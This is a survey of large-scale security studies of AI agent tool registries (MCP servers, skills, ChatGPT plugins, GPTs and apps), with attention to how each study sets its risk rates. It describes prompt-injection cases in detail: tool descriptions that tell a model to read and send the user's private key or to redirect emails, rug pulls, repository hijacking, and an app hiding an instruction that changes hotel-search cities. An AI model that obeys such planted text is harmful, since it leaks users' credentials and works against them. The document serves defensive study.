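# The security of AI agent tool ecosystems: what large-scale measurement studies show

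## How agents get their tools and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, often over many steps without a person approving each one. The model only produces text, so it depends on other programs to read a mailbox, query a database or change a file. Strangers publish many of these programs through registries, which are public sites that list tools for users or agents to find.

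Two formats dominate how agents get their tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is an open standard that AI applications use to discover and call external tools. Skills, which Anthropic introduced in October 2025, are folders of written instructions, with optional scripts, that an agent loads and follows. Both have spread quickly. The protocol's maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits for building with MCP (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, found that nine supported skills and eight supported MCP.

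Since 2025, researchers have crawled, scanned, probed and run tens of thousands of agent tools to find out how many are dangerous. Their headline rates range from under 1% to 97%. Much of that spread comes from what each study counted and what it divided by, so it helps to know how a tool reaches an agent before looking at the numbers.

### One request, from listing to result

A user who wants an agent to check the weather might find a listing for "weather-mcp" in a registry. The listing describes an MCP server, a program that offers tools over MCP. The user connects the server to a host, the AI application that runs the tools the model chooses, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. This usually means adding a few lines to a configuration file, according to *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025). The lines contain either a command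 that starts the server on the user's machine or the web address of a server running elsewhere, and sometimes an access token.

The host then sends the server a `tools/list` request. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the server replies with a definition of each tool: a name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema of the inputs it accepts. Here the server might list one tool, `get_weather`, with one text field for a city. The host combines this definition with those from every other connected server and those of its own built-in tools, then sends the whole list to the model with the standing instructions and the conversation so far.

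When the user asks about the weather in New York, the model picks `get_weather` and fills in the city. The model only outputs this choice as text, and the host acts on it by sending a `tools/call` request. The server then runs its code, and the result (72°F, partly cloudy) goes back into the model's context. The model then writes an answer or calls another tool.

Third-party text enters the model's context twice, as the tool's description and as its result, and the model's text enters third-party code once, as the input to the call. Most of the hazards below arise at one of these three points. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, using "should" rather than the "must" of its binding rules. Li and Gao found that the four hosts they surveyed ask for confirmation by default but also offer an auto-run mode that skips it. An agent that works alone for hours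 needs something like auto-run, so the agents with the most freedom tend to run without a human check.

The July 2026 revision of the protocol removed the handshake that opened each session between host and server. Studies based on earlier versions still describe it, but the path from listing to result is otherwise the same.

### Where the code runs

A local MCP server is a process on the user's computer. Padilla (2026) notes in *Exposed by Design* that local servers run under the user's identity, with access to the user's files and environment, and can't be reached from another network. A remote server is a web service on someone else's machine. Its operator can change the code at any time without any change on the user's side, and anyone on the internet can call it unless the operator adds a login. A flaw in a local server therefore endangers the user who installed it, while a flaw in a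 remote server primarily endangers the operator's databases and internal network, along with whatever users have entrusted to the service.

A skill has no server. *@skills* (2026) describes installation as copying a folder into a directory that the agent reads, such as `.claude/skills/`. The folder must contain a SKILL.md file, which opens with the skill's name and a short description. According to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), the agent puts the name and description of every installed skill into the model's instructions at startup. If the model judges a skill relevant to the task, it reads the rest of SKILL.md and opens further files only as it needs them. It can also save space in the context by running a bundled script without ever reading its code.

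Skills run locally with the user's full privileges, and so do local MCP servers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, contrast skills with MCP on the basis of these privileges, but the contrast holds only for remote MCP servers. Skills differ from MCP servers in that their main content is instructions. A skill with no code can still cause shell commands to run, because the host supplies the shell. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, a study of the skill registry ClawHub, conclude that the same skill text can have different powers on different hosts, so the text alone is not enough to determine what a skill can do.

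In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a plugin is a directory that bundles skills with MCP servers and other extensions, so installing one plugin can add several skills and MCP servers at once.

### Registries that hold files and registries that hold links

Some registries, such as npm for JavaScript packages and Smithery for MCP, store the tools they list. Others keep only an index of links to code hosted elsewhere. Li and Gao studied four such indexes (mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP) and found that over 99% of their entries pointed to GitHub, the code-hosting site. Liu and colleagues collected the skills they studied from two registries that also index public repositories. When a registry only links to code, the owner can rewrite, move or delete that code without the entry changing.

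The official MCP Registry also holds links, stored as metadata. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, each entry points to a package on npm, the Python registry PyPI or Docker Hub, or to the address of a remote server. Publishers must prove that they own the GitHub account or web domain tied to their server's name. For npm packages, Model Context Protocol also documents a check that the package's own metadata contains the same server name. These checks establish who published an entry but not what its code does. The registry leaves security scanning to the package registries and to the marketplaces that copy from it.

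### The hazards

Over-privilege is access or capability beyond what a tool's stated function or the user's task requires. For example, a weather tool only needs to contact one weather service, so it is over-privileged if its server can also read every file in the user's home directory, even if no one abuses that access. Local servers and skills that run without a sandbox have this excess access by default.

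Tool poisoning means putting instructions in a tool's description or metadata to steer the model against the user's interest. The security company Invariant Labs named the attack in *MCP Security Notification* (2025). Li and Gao illustrate it with a tool that adds two numbers. Its description contains an instruction to first read the user's private login key and pass the contents in an extra field, "sidenote". A model that complies reads the key with the host's file reader and sends it to the attacker's server along with the numbers to be added. The tool's code can be ordinary addition, so a scan of the code would find nothing. In another of their examples, the adding tool's description contains an instruction to redirect emails that the agent sends with a different, legitimate tool. This attack works even if the agent never calls the adding tool.

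A related but milder problem is description-code inconsistency, which is any mismatch between a tool's description and what its code does. For example, a tool described as only reading a calendar might also delete old entries. The mismatch may be deliberate deception, or the developer may have forgotten to update the description.

A server can also change a tool after a user approves it, an attack that security writers call a rug pull. Willison (2025) relays an example in which a user approves a safe-looking tool on the first day, and by the seventh it is sending the user's API keys to an attacker. MCP allows a server's tool list to change over time. Hosts can subscribe to notices of these changes, but the server that makes the change also sends the notice. The official registry's history cannot reveal such changes either, because its record format has no place for tool definitions. Kraishan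 (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, went through all 72,606 version records in the registry and found no tool definitions.

A lookalike name is close enough to a trusted name to be mistaken for it. Typosquatting relies on a misspelling, while affix-squatting adds a plausible prefix or suffix, as when a stranger publishes `package-mcp-server` beside the genuine `package-mcp`. Affix-squatting suits this ecosystem because developers add "mcp" and "server" to names in different orders, with no standard convention.

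In repository hijacking, an attacker takes over the address a registry entry points to after its owner has renamed, deleted or abandoned it. GitHub frees the name of a deleted account after 90 days. Whoever registers that name and recreates the repository takes over the registry entry and the trust users had placed in it. Renamed accounts carry a similar risk because GitHub stops redirecting visitors from the old address to the new one once someone claims the old name and recreates the repository there.

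Vulnerable code contains a flaw that an attacker can exploit, even though the tool's developer meant no harm. Li and Gao found a chart-drawing server that passed its input directly to `eval`, a Python function that executes text as code. Anyone who can influence what the model writes in that input, for instance through a web page the agent has read, may be able to run commands on the machine.

Missing authentication is a risk for remote servers. Padilla points out that `tools/list` gives a stranger a machine-readable list of everything a server can do, and that MCP does not require login through OAuth, the usual web standard. If a company puts its customer database behind such a server without a login, an outsider can list the available queries and run them.

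### From listed to used

A tool can be listed, retrievable, runnable, reachable, installed or used, and studies stop at different points along this chain.

A server is listed if a registry has an entry for it, and retrievable if the link still leads to code somebody can download. Kraishan obtained code for 14,353 of the 21,643 servers in the official registry. A server is runnable if its program starts. A study discussed in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) collected 64,611 distinct servers and got a little over 37,000 running. A remote server is reachable if it answers over the network, which Padilla could confirm for 640.

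Whether a tool is installed and used matters most for harm, but evidence on both is the thinnest. A December 2026 ranking, AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*, obtained download counts for 24,806 of 78,140 listings and reports that no MCP registry publishes usage. The available counts are also loose proxies for use. Xiong and Zhang treat downloads as a measure of attention rather than active use, and they excluded ClawHub's install counters because those undercount.

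A server can skip stages of this chain. A closed-source remote server can be reachable and heavily used even though outsiders cannot retrieve its code, and a local server can be popular even though it is never reachable from outside.

### Flagged, vulnerable, malicious

A flagged tool is one that triggered a scanner alert. A vulnerable tool has a flaw that someone could exploit. A malicious tool is one that its author built to do harm. A finding of malice requires much more evidence than an alert. An alert may require only a matching text pattern, and when Kraishan checked a sample of the study's own alerts by hand, just over half were correct. To show that a tool is vulnerable, researchers must find a path by which an outsider's input reaches a dangerous operation. To classify a tool as malicious, Liu and colleagues required harmful behaviour, such as credential theft, and signs in the implementation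 that the abuse was intentional rather than a bug. Their example is an arithmetic skill whose script also opened a connection that gave an attacker a command line on the user's machine.

The absence of an alert is also ambiguous. Schipper, who runs a scanner of MCP servers, observes that dashboards show the same green whether a scanner examined and cleared a server or never read its source code.

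A hypothetical registry of 1,000 tools shows how much a reported rate depends on what is counted and what it is divided by. Researchers can download code for 800 of the tools, and a scanner flags 400 of those. Manual review confirms an exploitable flaw in 80 of the flagged tools and deliberate malice in 4 others. Separately, 100 remote servers answer a probe, and 60 of them require no login.

| Finding | Tools | Denominator | Rate |
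|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 800 with code | 50% |
| Flagged | 400 | 1,000 listed | 40% |
| Vulnerable | 80 | 400 flagged | 20% |
| Vulnerable | 80 | 1,000 listed | 8% |
| No authentication | 60 | 100 live remote servers | 60% |
| No authentication | 60 | 1,000 listed | 6% |
| Malicious | 4 | 400 flagged | 1% |
| Malicious | 4 | 1,000 listed | 0.4% |

One could accurately report the share of "risky" tools in this registry as 60% or 0.4%, depending on what counts as risky. Weighting tools by use would change the figures again. Suppose one of the 80 vulnerable tools receives 30% of all calls, while the four malicious ones have barely been installed. Then at least 30% of calls would go to a vulnerable tool and almost none to a malicious one.

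### What each method can see

Researchers have five main ways to study agent tools. One is a crawl, which copies a registry's listings. It shows names, owners, dead links and download counts across the whole registry, but not how the tools behave.

Static analysis examines a tool's code or text without running it. It also works at scale, but only on what researchers can retrieve, and simple versions cannot follow a value through a program. Kraishan's scanner, which matched text patterns in up to 40 files per repository, reliably found software dependencies that had no fixed version but was poor at telling whether an input reached a command line.

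Dynamic analysis means running a tool, or sending requests to a live one, and observing what it does. Probing a live remote server shows whether it requires a login and which tools it offers, which may differ from those in the published code. But the logins that protect servers also block scanners, as Sohail (2026) points out in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*. Data on tools from live probing therefore comes disproportionately from servers that don't require a login.

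Sandboxed execution is the most direct way to observe malicious behavior. Liu and colleagues ran each suspicious skill in an isolated container with fake credentials as bait, and recorded its network traffic and system calls. Each run lasted at most 60 seconds, so a skill that waited longer to act would have looked harmless, as would one that needed a trigger the researchers did not supply.

Finally, incident records document harm or compromise that has already happened. They cover only cases that someone noticed and made public, and they don't include the total needed to calculate how often incidents occur.

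## Crawls of plugin and custom-GPT stores

Researchers were crawling stores of tools for language models before MCP existed. OpenAI added third-party plugins to ChatGPT in March 2023. That November it introduced GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that anyone could customize with instructions, files and tools. Within two months, users had made more than three million. The first studies of these stores already reported rates of bad tools ranging from 0.06% to 54%.

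### What plugins could do

A ChatGPT plugin consisted of two text files, a manifest and an API specification, that pointed to a developer's server. The manifest held the plugin's name, one description for people and another for the model, and a link to a privacy policy. The API specification listed the requests ChatGPT could send to the server and the data each should include. Once a user enabled a plugin, ChatGPT added the description written for the model and the list of requests to the model's context, much as a host now does with MCP tool definitions.

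In *LLM Platform Security*, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) examined 268 plugins in OpenAI's store on June 6, 2023. They listed ways plugins, users and the platform could attack one another, then read the plugins' files by hand. If a plugin looked capable of an attack, they installed and tested it. By their count, 35 plugins could harvest user data, 27 could help hijack a user's account with another service, and 14 could capture every request on a particular topic.

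These figures count capabilities, and Iqbal and colleagues point out that a risky plugin might reflect a bug or careless design rather than a malicious developer. Some plugins were risky because of the job they did. ChatSSHPlug, which managed remote servers, asked users for the passwords or private keys to those servers. An honest developer might want them for that purpose, but anyone who broke into the developer's systems would get them too.

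Other problems came from the plugin descriptions that developers write for the model. Expedia's description included an instruction to "ALWAYS" use its plugin for "ANY" travel question. When the researchers enabled it alongside two rival travel plugins, ChatGPT used Expedia's without asking which one they preferred. The description of AMZPRO, a plugin for writing Amazon product listings, included an instruction to reply in English. When AMZPRO was enabled but not in use, ChatGPT still answered an Urdu request in English.

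The store also listed two plugins called Upskillr, with identical files but different developers. The apparent copy's server didn't respond, so the researchers couldn't tell whether its developer meant any harm. They reported the issues to OpenAI, which replied that there was no security risk to the platform. The researchers answered that users and other plugins were at risk as well.

### What Actions asked for

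OpenAI later moved plugins into custom GPTs under the name Actions. Like a plugin, an Action connects to an outside web service and is described in a specification that the model reads. For *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024), Wu, Jaff and colleagues collected 119,274 GPTs in May 2024, mostly through third-party indexes because OpenAI offered no way to download its catalog. Only 4.6% of the GPTs had an Action, and 83% of the Actions came from someone other than the GPT's developer.

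An Action's specification describes each piece of data it takes, which let Wu and colleagues study data collection without running the Actions. They had a language model sort the descriptions into 145 types of data, and human reviewers who checked 2,013 of the results judged about 92% correct. Half of the Actions took five or more types, and a fifth took at least ten. *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* (Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) later analyzed 5,286 GPTs that used 44,102 parameters in calls to outside services, or about eight per GPT.

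The breadth of the fields an Action collects matters more than their number. For example, a recipe GPT called Healthy Chef had two Actions. One found recipes and collected the user's ingredients and dietary preferences. The other served advertisements and collected the user's entire question, including health details.

Wu and colleagues also report that 9.1% of GPTs with Actions, or about 0.4% of all GPTs in the crawl, collected passwords, API keys or other credentials through those Actions, which OpenAI prohibited. Most of these cases involved API keys, which people commonly use to connect one service to another. Only 0.7% of GPTs with Actions collected passwords.

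OpenAI required a privacy policy for every Action. When the researchers used a language model to compare the policies with the declared data, only 5.8% of Actions clearly disclosed everything they collected. A manual check found the model's comparisons right about 87% of the time, so the 5.8% figure is approximate. The policies were often useless. Among those that appeared more than once, a third belonged to other services, such as GitHub or Google, and 27% were empty. Much of this looks like neglect. Nearly 2% of GPTs with Actions still contained "OpenAI Profile", a sample Action from OpenAI's creation page that did nothing a GPT needed.

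### Counting malicious apps and misused GPTs

In the widest crawl, reported in *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores*, Hou, Zhao and Wang (2024) gathered 786,036 apps from six stores over five months, most of them from OpenAI's GPT Store. They could obtain the instructions, the hidden text that tells the model how to behave, for only 57,317 apps. They classified 15,996 of these, or 28%, as having "malicious intent".

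That label covers much more than attacks on users. An app received it if a language model gave its instructions a high enough toxicity score and the instructions contained at least two words from a list of toxic terms. The most frequent matches included "intimate", "love", "fight" and "power", so a romantic or violent role-playing character could easily meet both conditions. About 85% of the flagged apps came from FlowGPT, where 54% of apps were flagged, compared with 3% in the GPT Store. The 26% rate for Character.AI is inflated because Hou and colleagues found apps there by searching for toxic keywords.

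They also asked apps to help with cybercrime, for example by writing a phishing email, and 616 did. They call these apps "exploitable", but the potential victims are mostly third parties, and the test does not show that an app would harm the person using it.

Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTRACKER*, focused on the GPT Store and used a stricter procedure. The store's home page displayed only about 200 GPTs, so they searched for the 10,000 most common English words every two weeks from March to October 2024 and found 755,297 GPTs. A language model scored each GPT's name, description and suggested opening prompts against OpenAI's rules. Two of the researchers then reviewed the 3,166 highest-scoring GPTs and counted only those that both judged to break the rules, which came to 2,051, or 0.27% of all the GPTs found.

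Most of these GPTs also offered something their users wanted. The largest categories were illegal activity, fraud, and economic harm such as gambling. The most popular GPT, with about 300,000 interactions, rewrote machine-generated text to get past AI detectors. One builder published 97 GPTs for that purpose in four hours.

A second search by Shen and colleagues is more relevant to GPTs that might harm their own users. They checked 26,275 web domains linked to GPTs and found 50 that at least four security vendors labeled malicious, mostly for phishing or malware. These domains appeared on 446 GPTs. One builder had made 80 GPTs that all displayed a link to a suspected malware site. Users had 139,435 conversations with those 80 GPTs, but nobody knows how many users clicked the link.

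The four-vendor threshold greatly affects the share of domains flagged. Hou and colleagues flagged a domain if even one vendor marked it as malicious or suspicious, which yielded about 9% of the 7,623 developer domains they checked. Shen and colleagues flagged 0.2% of theirs. Google's Safe Browsing service flagged no domains in the first set and three in the second.

Events this rare are easy to miss in a small sample. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) reports no malicious redirects in tests of 1,000 GPTs. At the rate found in the larger crawl, a random sample of 1,000 would contain, on average, less than one GPT with a flagged domain of any kind.

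| Finding | Count | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugins able to harvest user data (Iqbal and colleagues) | 35 | 268 plugins | 13% |
| GPTs with Actions that collect credentials (Wu and colleagues) | about 500 | GPTs with an Action | 9.1% |
| The same GPTs | about 500 | 119,274 GPTs | 0.4% |
| Apps with "malicious intent" (Hou and colleagues) | 15,996 | 57,317 apps with known instructions | 28% |
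| The same apps | 15,996 | 786,036 apps | 2% |
| GPTs that openly broke policy (Shen and colleagues) | 2,051 | 755,297 GPTs | 0.27% |
| GPTs linked to a flagged domain (Shen and colleagues) | 446 | 755,297 GPTs | 0.06% |

### What the crawlers could not read

All of these studies relied on what developers declared. An Action's specification might show that it takes the name of a city, but its code ran on the developer's server, where the crawler couldn't inspect it. The developer could discard the city name, store it or sell it, and the specification would look the same. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method also misses data that an Action requests only while running. Shen and colleagues scanned the addresses of 90 outside services that misused GPTs connected to and found no malicious domains, but they caution that such a scan can't establish what a service will return.

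Declared data can also overstate what Actions collect from users. Hou and colleagues report that 29% of Actions collected sensitive data that their privacy policies didn't mention. The US National Park Service's data service is among the worst on their list, flagged for "video", "passport", "longitude" and six other terms. Several of those terms could describe the park information it publishes just as well as data it collects from users.

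The GPT Store also hid each GPT's instructions from everyone except its builder, so Hou and colleagues had to reverse-engineer them and succeeded for 3.5% of the GPTs they collected. Prompting every GPT would have avoided this problem, but under OpenAI's message limits, even one prompt each would have taken Shen and colleagues four to six years. They would therefore have missed a builder who kept bad intentions out of the public text and linked no domain.

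The store displayed rounded interaction counts, so evidence on use was a little better than it is for MCP. About 89% of ordinary GPTs had 100 interactions or fewer. The counts don't show which Actions ran or what data those Actions received.

### Servers elsewhere, tools at home

The code behind plugins and Actions ran on developers' servers, and a GPT's built-in tools, such as its code interpreter, ran on OpenAI's. A malicious Action could keep whatever the model sent it and return text meant to mislead the model, but it had no direct access to the user's files. It could take over a machine only if the user handed over a password or visited a harmful site. No store crawl could have found a tool whose code attacked the user's computer, because the code never reached it. A skill or a local MCP server, by contrast, starts with the user's own privileges.

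Central hosting also made cleanup easier. Shen and colleagues reported 1,804 misused GPTs to OpenAI on September 11, 2024, and by September 25 OpenAI had removed 1,316 of them for all users. By contrast, removing a skill from a registry doesn't remove the copies users have already installed.

OpenAI said it would remove plugins that changed after review, but a developer who ran a plugin's server could change the code there without touching the files OpenAI had reviewed. Remote MCP servers have the same weakness. Iqbal and colleagues suggested that platforms host the code themselves and review each update.

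Several early findings recurred in MCP and skill registries. The lookalike of Upskillr was an early example of the lookalike names found there. Expedia's "ALWAYS" instruction used the same channel as tool poisoning, although it worked against users only if they didn't want Expedia. Hou and colleagues found that 35% of the apps they could check had descriptions that matched their instructions poorly, mostly because details were missing or didn't match. Later studies look for the same kind of mismatch between descriptions and code.

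Other findings have less bearing on the newer tools. Most of the apps that Hou and colleagues flagged had sexual, violent or profane instructions, and the misused GPTs that Shen and colleagues counted most often involved illegal activity or fraud. These are largely content moderation problems in chatbot stores. Wu and colleagues' method would transfer to MCP tools, which declare their input fields, but skills do not declare any. Repository hijacking had no close counterpart among GPTs, since OpenAI stored the ones it listed.

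### After the GPT Store

OpenAI is closing the GPT Store. Personal accounts can no longer create or publish GPTs, according to OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*. OpenAI plans to retire existing GPTs on December 11, 2026, though some workspaces have until February 2027. It is moving creators to a new format that it again calls plugins, which bundle reusable instructions, reference files and connected apps.

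The apps come from a newer store, which OpenAI opened in December 2025. Wang, Jha and Lin (2026) crawled it in May 2026 for *Confused ChatGPT* and found that it had grown from 122 apps to 888 in five months. Each app is a remote MCP server that its developer runs and OpenAI reviews before listing. Apps can also display their own interface inside the chat and use it to send messages to the model.

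Unrelated apps share the context of one conversation, as plugins and Actions did before them. Wang and colleagues showed how one app could use this to interfere with another. Their test app added an instruction to the conversation to replace Tokyo with Osaka in hotel searches. When the user later used a legitimate booking app, the model sent it the wrong city. Undocumented settings let the test app hide the instruction from the user and give it the same priority as the platform's own instructions. The researchers carried out attacks of this kind on six ChatGPT models. They reported the settings to OpenAI, but the settings still worked when they wrote the paper.

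The study demonstrates an attack but doesn't estimate how many apps carry one out. The follow-up messages that the researchers checked by hand in real apps were benign, such as a recipe app's request to the model for substitute ingredients. But many apps assemble these messages while running, often from content on the developer's server, so reviewers can't determine before publication what an app will send.

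AI coding extensions, which add assistants to a programmer's editor, are another successor market. *My productivity is boosted, but ...* (2025), a study of user reviews rather than security, identified 1,085 AI assistants among 66,053 Visual Studio Code extensions. The ten most popular accounted for 86% of installations, so their security matters most.

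## Registry listings: dead entries, abandoned projects and lookalike names

Registries of MCP servers and skills are easier to study than the GPT Store was, because most of their entries link to public code. Their entries are harder to count, because the same project can appear in several registries and a listing can remain after the code it links to is gone. Researchers can still tell from listings alone whether a tool's code is available and whether a stranger could take over its address or imitate its name.

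### How many tools there are

*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) used a program called MCPCrawler to collect listings from six MCP marketplaces between July 26 and September 12, 2025. The program merged listings that seemed to belong to the same project, mainly by comparing GitHub addresses, names, descriptions and authors, which left 17,630 entries. It then removed entries that looked worthless, such as empty placeholder repositories, unmodified templates, and forks (copies of someone else's repository) with nothing added. This left 8,401 projects, of which 8,060 were servers and 341 were clients, the programs that connect to servers. The paper also gives the totals before and after this removal as 17,313 and 8,656.

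The share of valid servers varied by marketplace, from 26% on MCP Market to 75% on Cursor Directory. When the researchers checked 500 entries by hand, the program's decisions about invalid servers were right 93.5% of the time. An invalid entry such as an empty repository makes the ecosystem look larger than it is but adds little danger, because it contains nothing to run.

A few weeks earlier, Li and Gao had counted 67,057 servers in six registries, four of which Guo and colleagues also crawled. They copied the listings of mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP, and queried Smithery through its API. npm has no category for MCP servers, so they searched its package names for "mcp" and kept the packages that depend on a known MCP software kit. Their total appears to be a sum over the registries that counts listings rather than projects, since they mention that some listings link to the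 same repository but don't describe merging them. More than 20,000 of the listings came from MCP Store, which MCPCrawler didn't cover.

Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, crawled the skill marketplaces ClawHub, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory in early 2026. They also searched GitHub's public activity data for repositories likely to contain skills, cloned them and looked for SKILL.md files. They retrieved 296,389 skills, and 238,180 remained after they removed exact copies. Many of these had no listing of their own. The repositories that Skills.sh links to contained 77,456 skills that the crawl of its listings had not retrieved.

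*Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026), contributed by the security company OX Security, covers 15,465 MCP servers from five registries. To find out where the servers run, OX reduced the listings to 5,095 distinct hostnames, the part of a web address that identifies a site or service. About 16% of these led to infrastructure outside the United States. That matters to companies with rules about where their data may go, although an operator can move a server at any time.

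| Crawl | Period | Sources | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Gao | June–July 2025 | Six MCP registries | 67,057 listings | No merging described |
| Guo and colleagues | July–September 2025 | Six MCP marketplaces | 17,630 entries | 8,401 projects |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | Early 2026 | Three skill marketplaces and GitHub | 296,389 skills | 238,180 skills |
| OX Security, in The Hacker News | 2026 | Five MCP registries | 15,465 listings | 5,095 hostnames |

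SkillsMP, an index of public skill files on GitHub, listed 1,640,440 skills on June 6, 2026, according to *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026). The difference from the earlier count of 238,180 reflects both growth and coverage, but we can't tell from the two crawls how much each contributed. MCP listings grew unevenly in 2025. While MCPCrawler was running, the number of servers on MCP.so barely changed, and most new listings appeared on MCP Market.

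### Copies and near-copies

Many of the listings in these registries are duplicates. The six marketplaces that Guo and colleagues crawled had 47,426 server listings but only 16,950 distinct servers, an average of 2.8 listings per server. The paper reports that 32.3% of projects appear in more than one marketplace in one passage and 41.9% in another. Neither figure easily explains that average, so some marketplaces probably list the same project more than once.

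The number of copies a crawl finds depends on its matching method. The simplest method compares hashes, short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. Changing a single character changes the hash, so this method finds only exact copies. Of the 1.43 million skills that *Skills Are Not Islands* could retrieve, 0.52% were identical by this test. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) applied looser matching to 137,470 skills and found that two-thirds had at least one clone. The collection contained 56,043 distinct concepts, so counting skills overstated its variety by a factor of 2.45.

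*SkillCenter* (2026) gives an example of a near-duplicate that exact matching misses. A repository called agent-skills-mirror contains a copy of a skill from Anthropic's collection with one cosmetic line changed. The two files have different hashes, but their similarity score is about 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Holzbauer and colleagues removed duplicates by hash, so their 238,180 skills must still include many near-copies. If their collection resembled the one in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, it would contain roughly 100,000 distinct concepts.

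Copies also distort risk rates. If one flawed skill has 50 lightly edited copies, a study that counts listings will report 51 flawed skills, while a study that merges clones will report one. If the original author then fixes the flaw, the copies will still have it. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* found that 67% of skills in groups of three or more clones with similar names had a more complete version elsewhere, often by a different author. Completeness here meant longer text, more code blocks and broader language coverage, so the figure doesn't show that the less complete copies are less secure.

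Prolific publishers have a similar effect on the numbers. The 17,611 skills that Holzbauer and colleagues retrieved from SkillsDirectory came from only 709 owners, or about 25 skills each. If one of those owners has a bad habit, such as pasting passwords into scripts, a scanner may count it 25 times. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a study of 6,309 skill listings, found a milder version of this on SkillsMP, where publishers in its sample averaged 4.1 listings each, compared with 1.7 on ClawHub. According to the paper, rates for SkillsMP are therefore closer to rates per publisher than per skill.

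### Dead links and idle projects

Li and Gao tested the links in the four link-only registries and found that 1,379 of 52,539 listings (2.6%) had dead links. The rate ranged from 0.14% on Pulse MCP to 6.75% on mcp.so. On MCP Store, 4.25% of listings had working links to empty repositories, and another 10% led to repositories without a README, the file that normally explains how to set up a server.

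Skills disappear from their listed locations more often. Holzbauer and colleagues found that 21,800 of the 112,631 listings on Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, about 19%, pointed to GitHub repositories that no longer contained the skill. ClawHub stores the files itself, and the researchers retrieved all 16,755 skills they found listed there. Many of the missing skills may only have moved. A skill is usually one folder among many in a repository, so a developer who reorganizes the folders can break a listing without abandoning the project.

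Registries can list remote servers that don't respond. Sohail tried to connect to 179 remote addresses from the official MCP Registry and Smithery, and only 76 (42%) accepted a connection within five seconds. The Smithery sample gave equal weight to popular, middling and obscure servers, so the 42% isn't an estimate for the whole ecosystem. OX reports a much lower failure rate: 2.3% of hostnames no longer resolve, meaning the internet's naming system has no address for them. But a hostname can still resolve when no server is running behind it.

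Commit dates, which record when someone last changed the code, are another way to measure neglect. Guo and colleagues report that 40.9% of valid servers had changed within the past 90 days and that 21.9% had been inactive for more than a year. The second figure can't be right as stated, because MCP had been public for less than a year when the crawl ended. The crawler's filter should also have removed any project idle for more than 12 months. The 21.9% may reflect missing dates or repositories that were never MCP servers, but it isn't good evidence of abandonment.

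Stricter criteria leave far fewer projects. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) started with 2,112 entries from two directories and found 1,774 accessible repositories. Only 473 of these met its standards for collaboration, activity, development history and popularity. Those standards exclude abandoned projects, but also personal experiments that their developers may never have intended to maintain.

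*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed an MCP registry for 89 days, criticizes the large security studies because their crawls mostly capture a single moment. A snapshot can't distinguish an abandoned project from one whose developer is taking a break.

### Taking over an abandoned address

Outdated listings can also let attackers hijack repositories. Li and Gao describe a server called Share, whose developer had renamed their GitHub account. MCP Market listed the server twice, under the old and new account names. Both listings would appear to work because GitHub forwards the old address to the new one. But if an attacker claimed the old account name and created a repository called Share there, the old listing would lead to the attacker's repository.

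Li and Gao found 304 listings that depended on this kind of forwarding and whose old account name seemed to be free. For 139 of them, the same server also had a newer listing under the new name. They found another 212 listings whose owners had deleted their accounts. Together, the two groups make up about 1% of the listings in the four registries.

The number an attacker could take over is probably lower. Li and Gao only checked whether GitHub reported that an account no longer existed, so some names may still have been in the 90-day waiting period. GitHub also retires the names of repositories that had reached a certain number of downloads, so a new owner of the account can't recreate them.

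Holzbauer and colleagues tested for this second protection by registering the abandoned account names themselves and entering the old repository names on GitHub to see whether it would allow them. They didn't create the repositories, so the existing forwarding stayed intact. Because they had to register every account by hand, they tested only repositories with at least five stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again.

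Seven repositories were open to hijacking, and 121 listed skills pointed to them. Skills.sh listed 77 of these skills, from five repositories. SkillsDirectory listed the other 44, and an attacker could have controlled all of them by claiming just two repositories. The researchers have kept the account names so that nobody else can use them.

The two marketplaces are exposed because their installation tools fetch skills directly from GitHub. Skills.sh also doesn't require publishers to log in. It indexes a skill when a user with usage reporting switched on installs it through the site's command-line tool. ClawHub distributes its own copies, which reduces the risk, and Holzbauer and colleagues recommended that the other two do the same. Neither they nor Li and Gao report a case of an attacker hijacking a listed tool this way.

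Six of the hostnames in the OX study were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. A new owner would receive requests from any agent still configured to use the old server. About 23 other hostnames (0.45%) used consumer tunneling services such as ngrok, which make a program on a personal computer reachable from the internet. OX concludes that these servers run on personal machines, probably on home networks.

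Some skills refer to web addresses that their developers never controlled. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the security company Manifold Security found some placeholder domains, the stand-in addresses that developers write in examples, sending visitors to scams. These domains appeared in 359,000 GitHub files but only 349 skills, so whoever set up the redirects was probably not targeting agents in particular.

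An attacker who has a developer's access token can take over a project without waiting for it to be abandoned. mcp.so lets developers post a sample configuration for their server and offers a template based on GitHub's own MCP server, which needs a GitHub token. Some developers misunderstood the template and pasted in their real tokens, even though their servers had nothing to do with GitHub.

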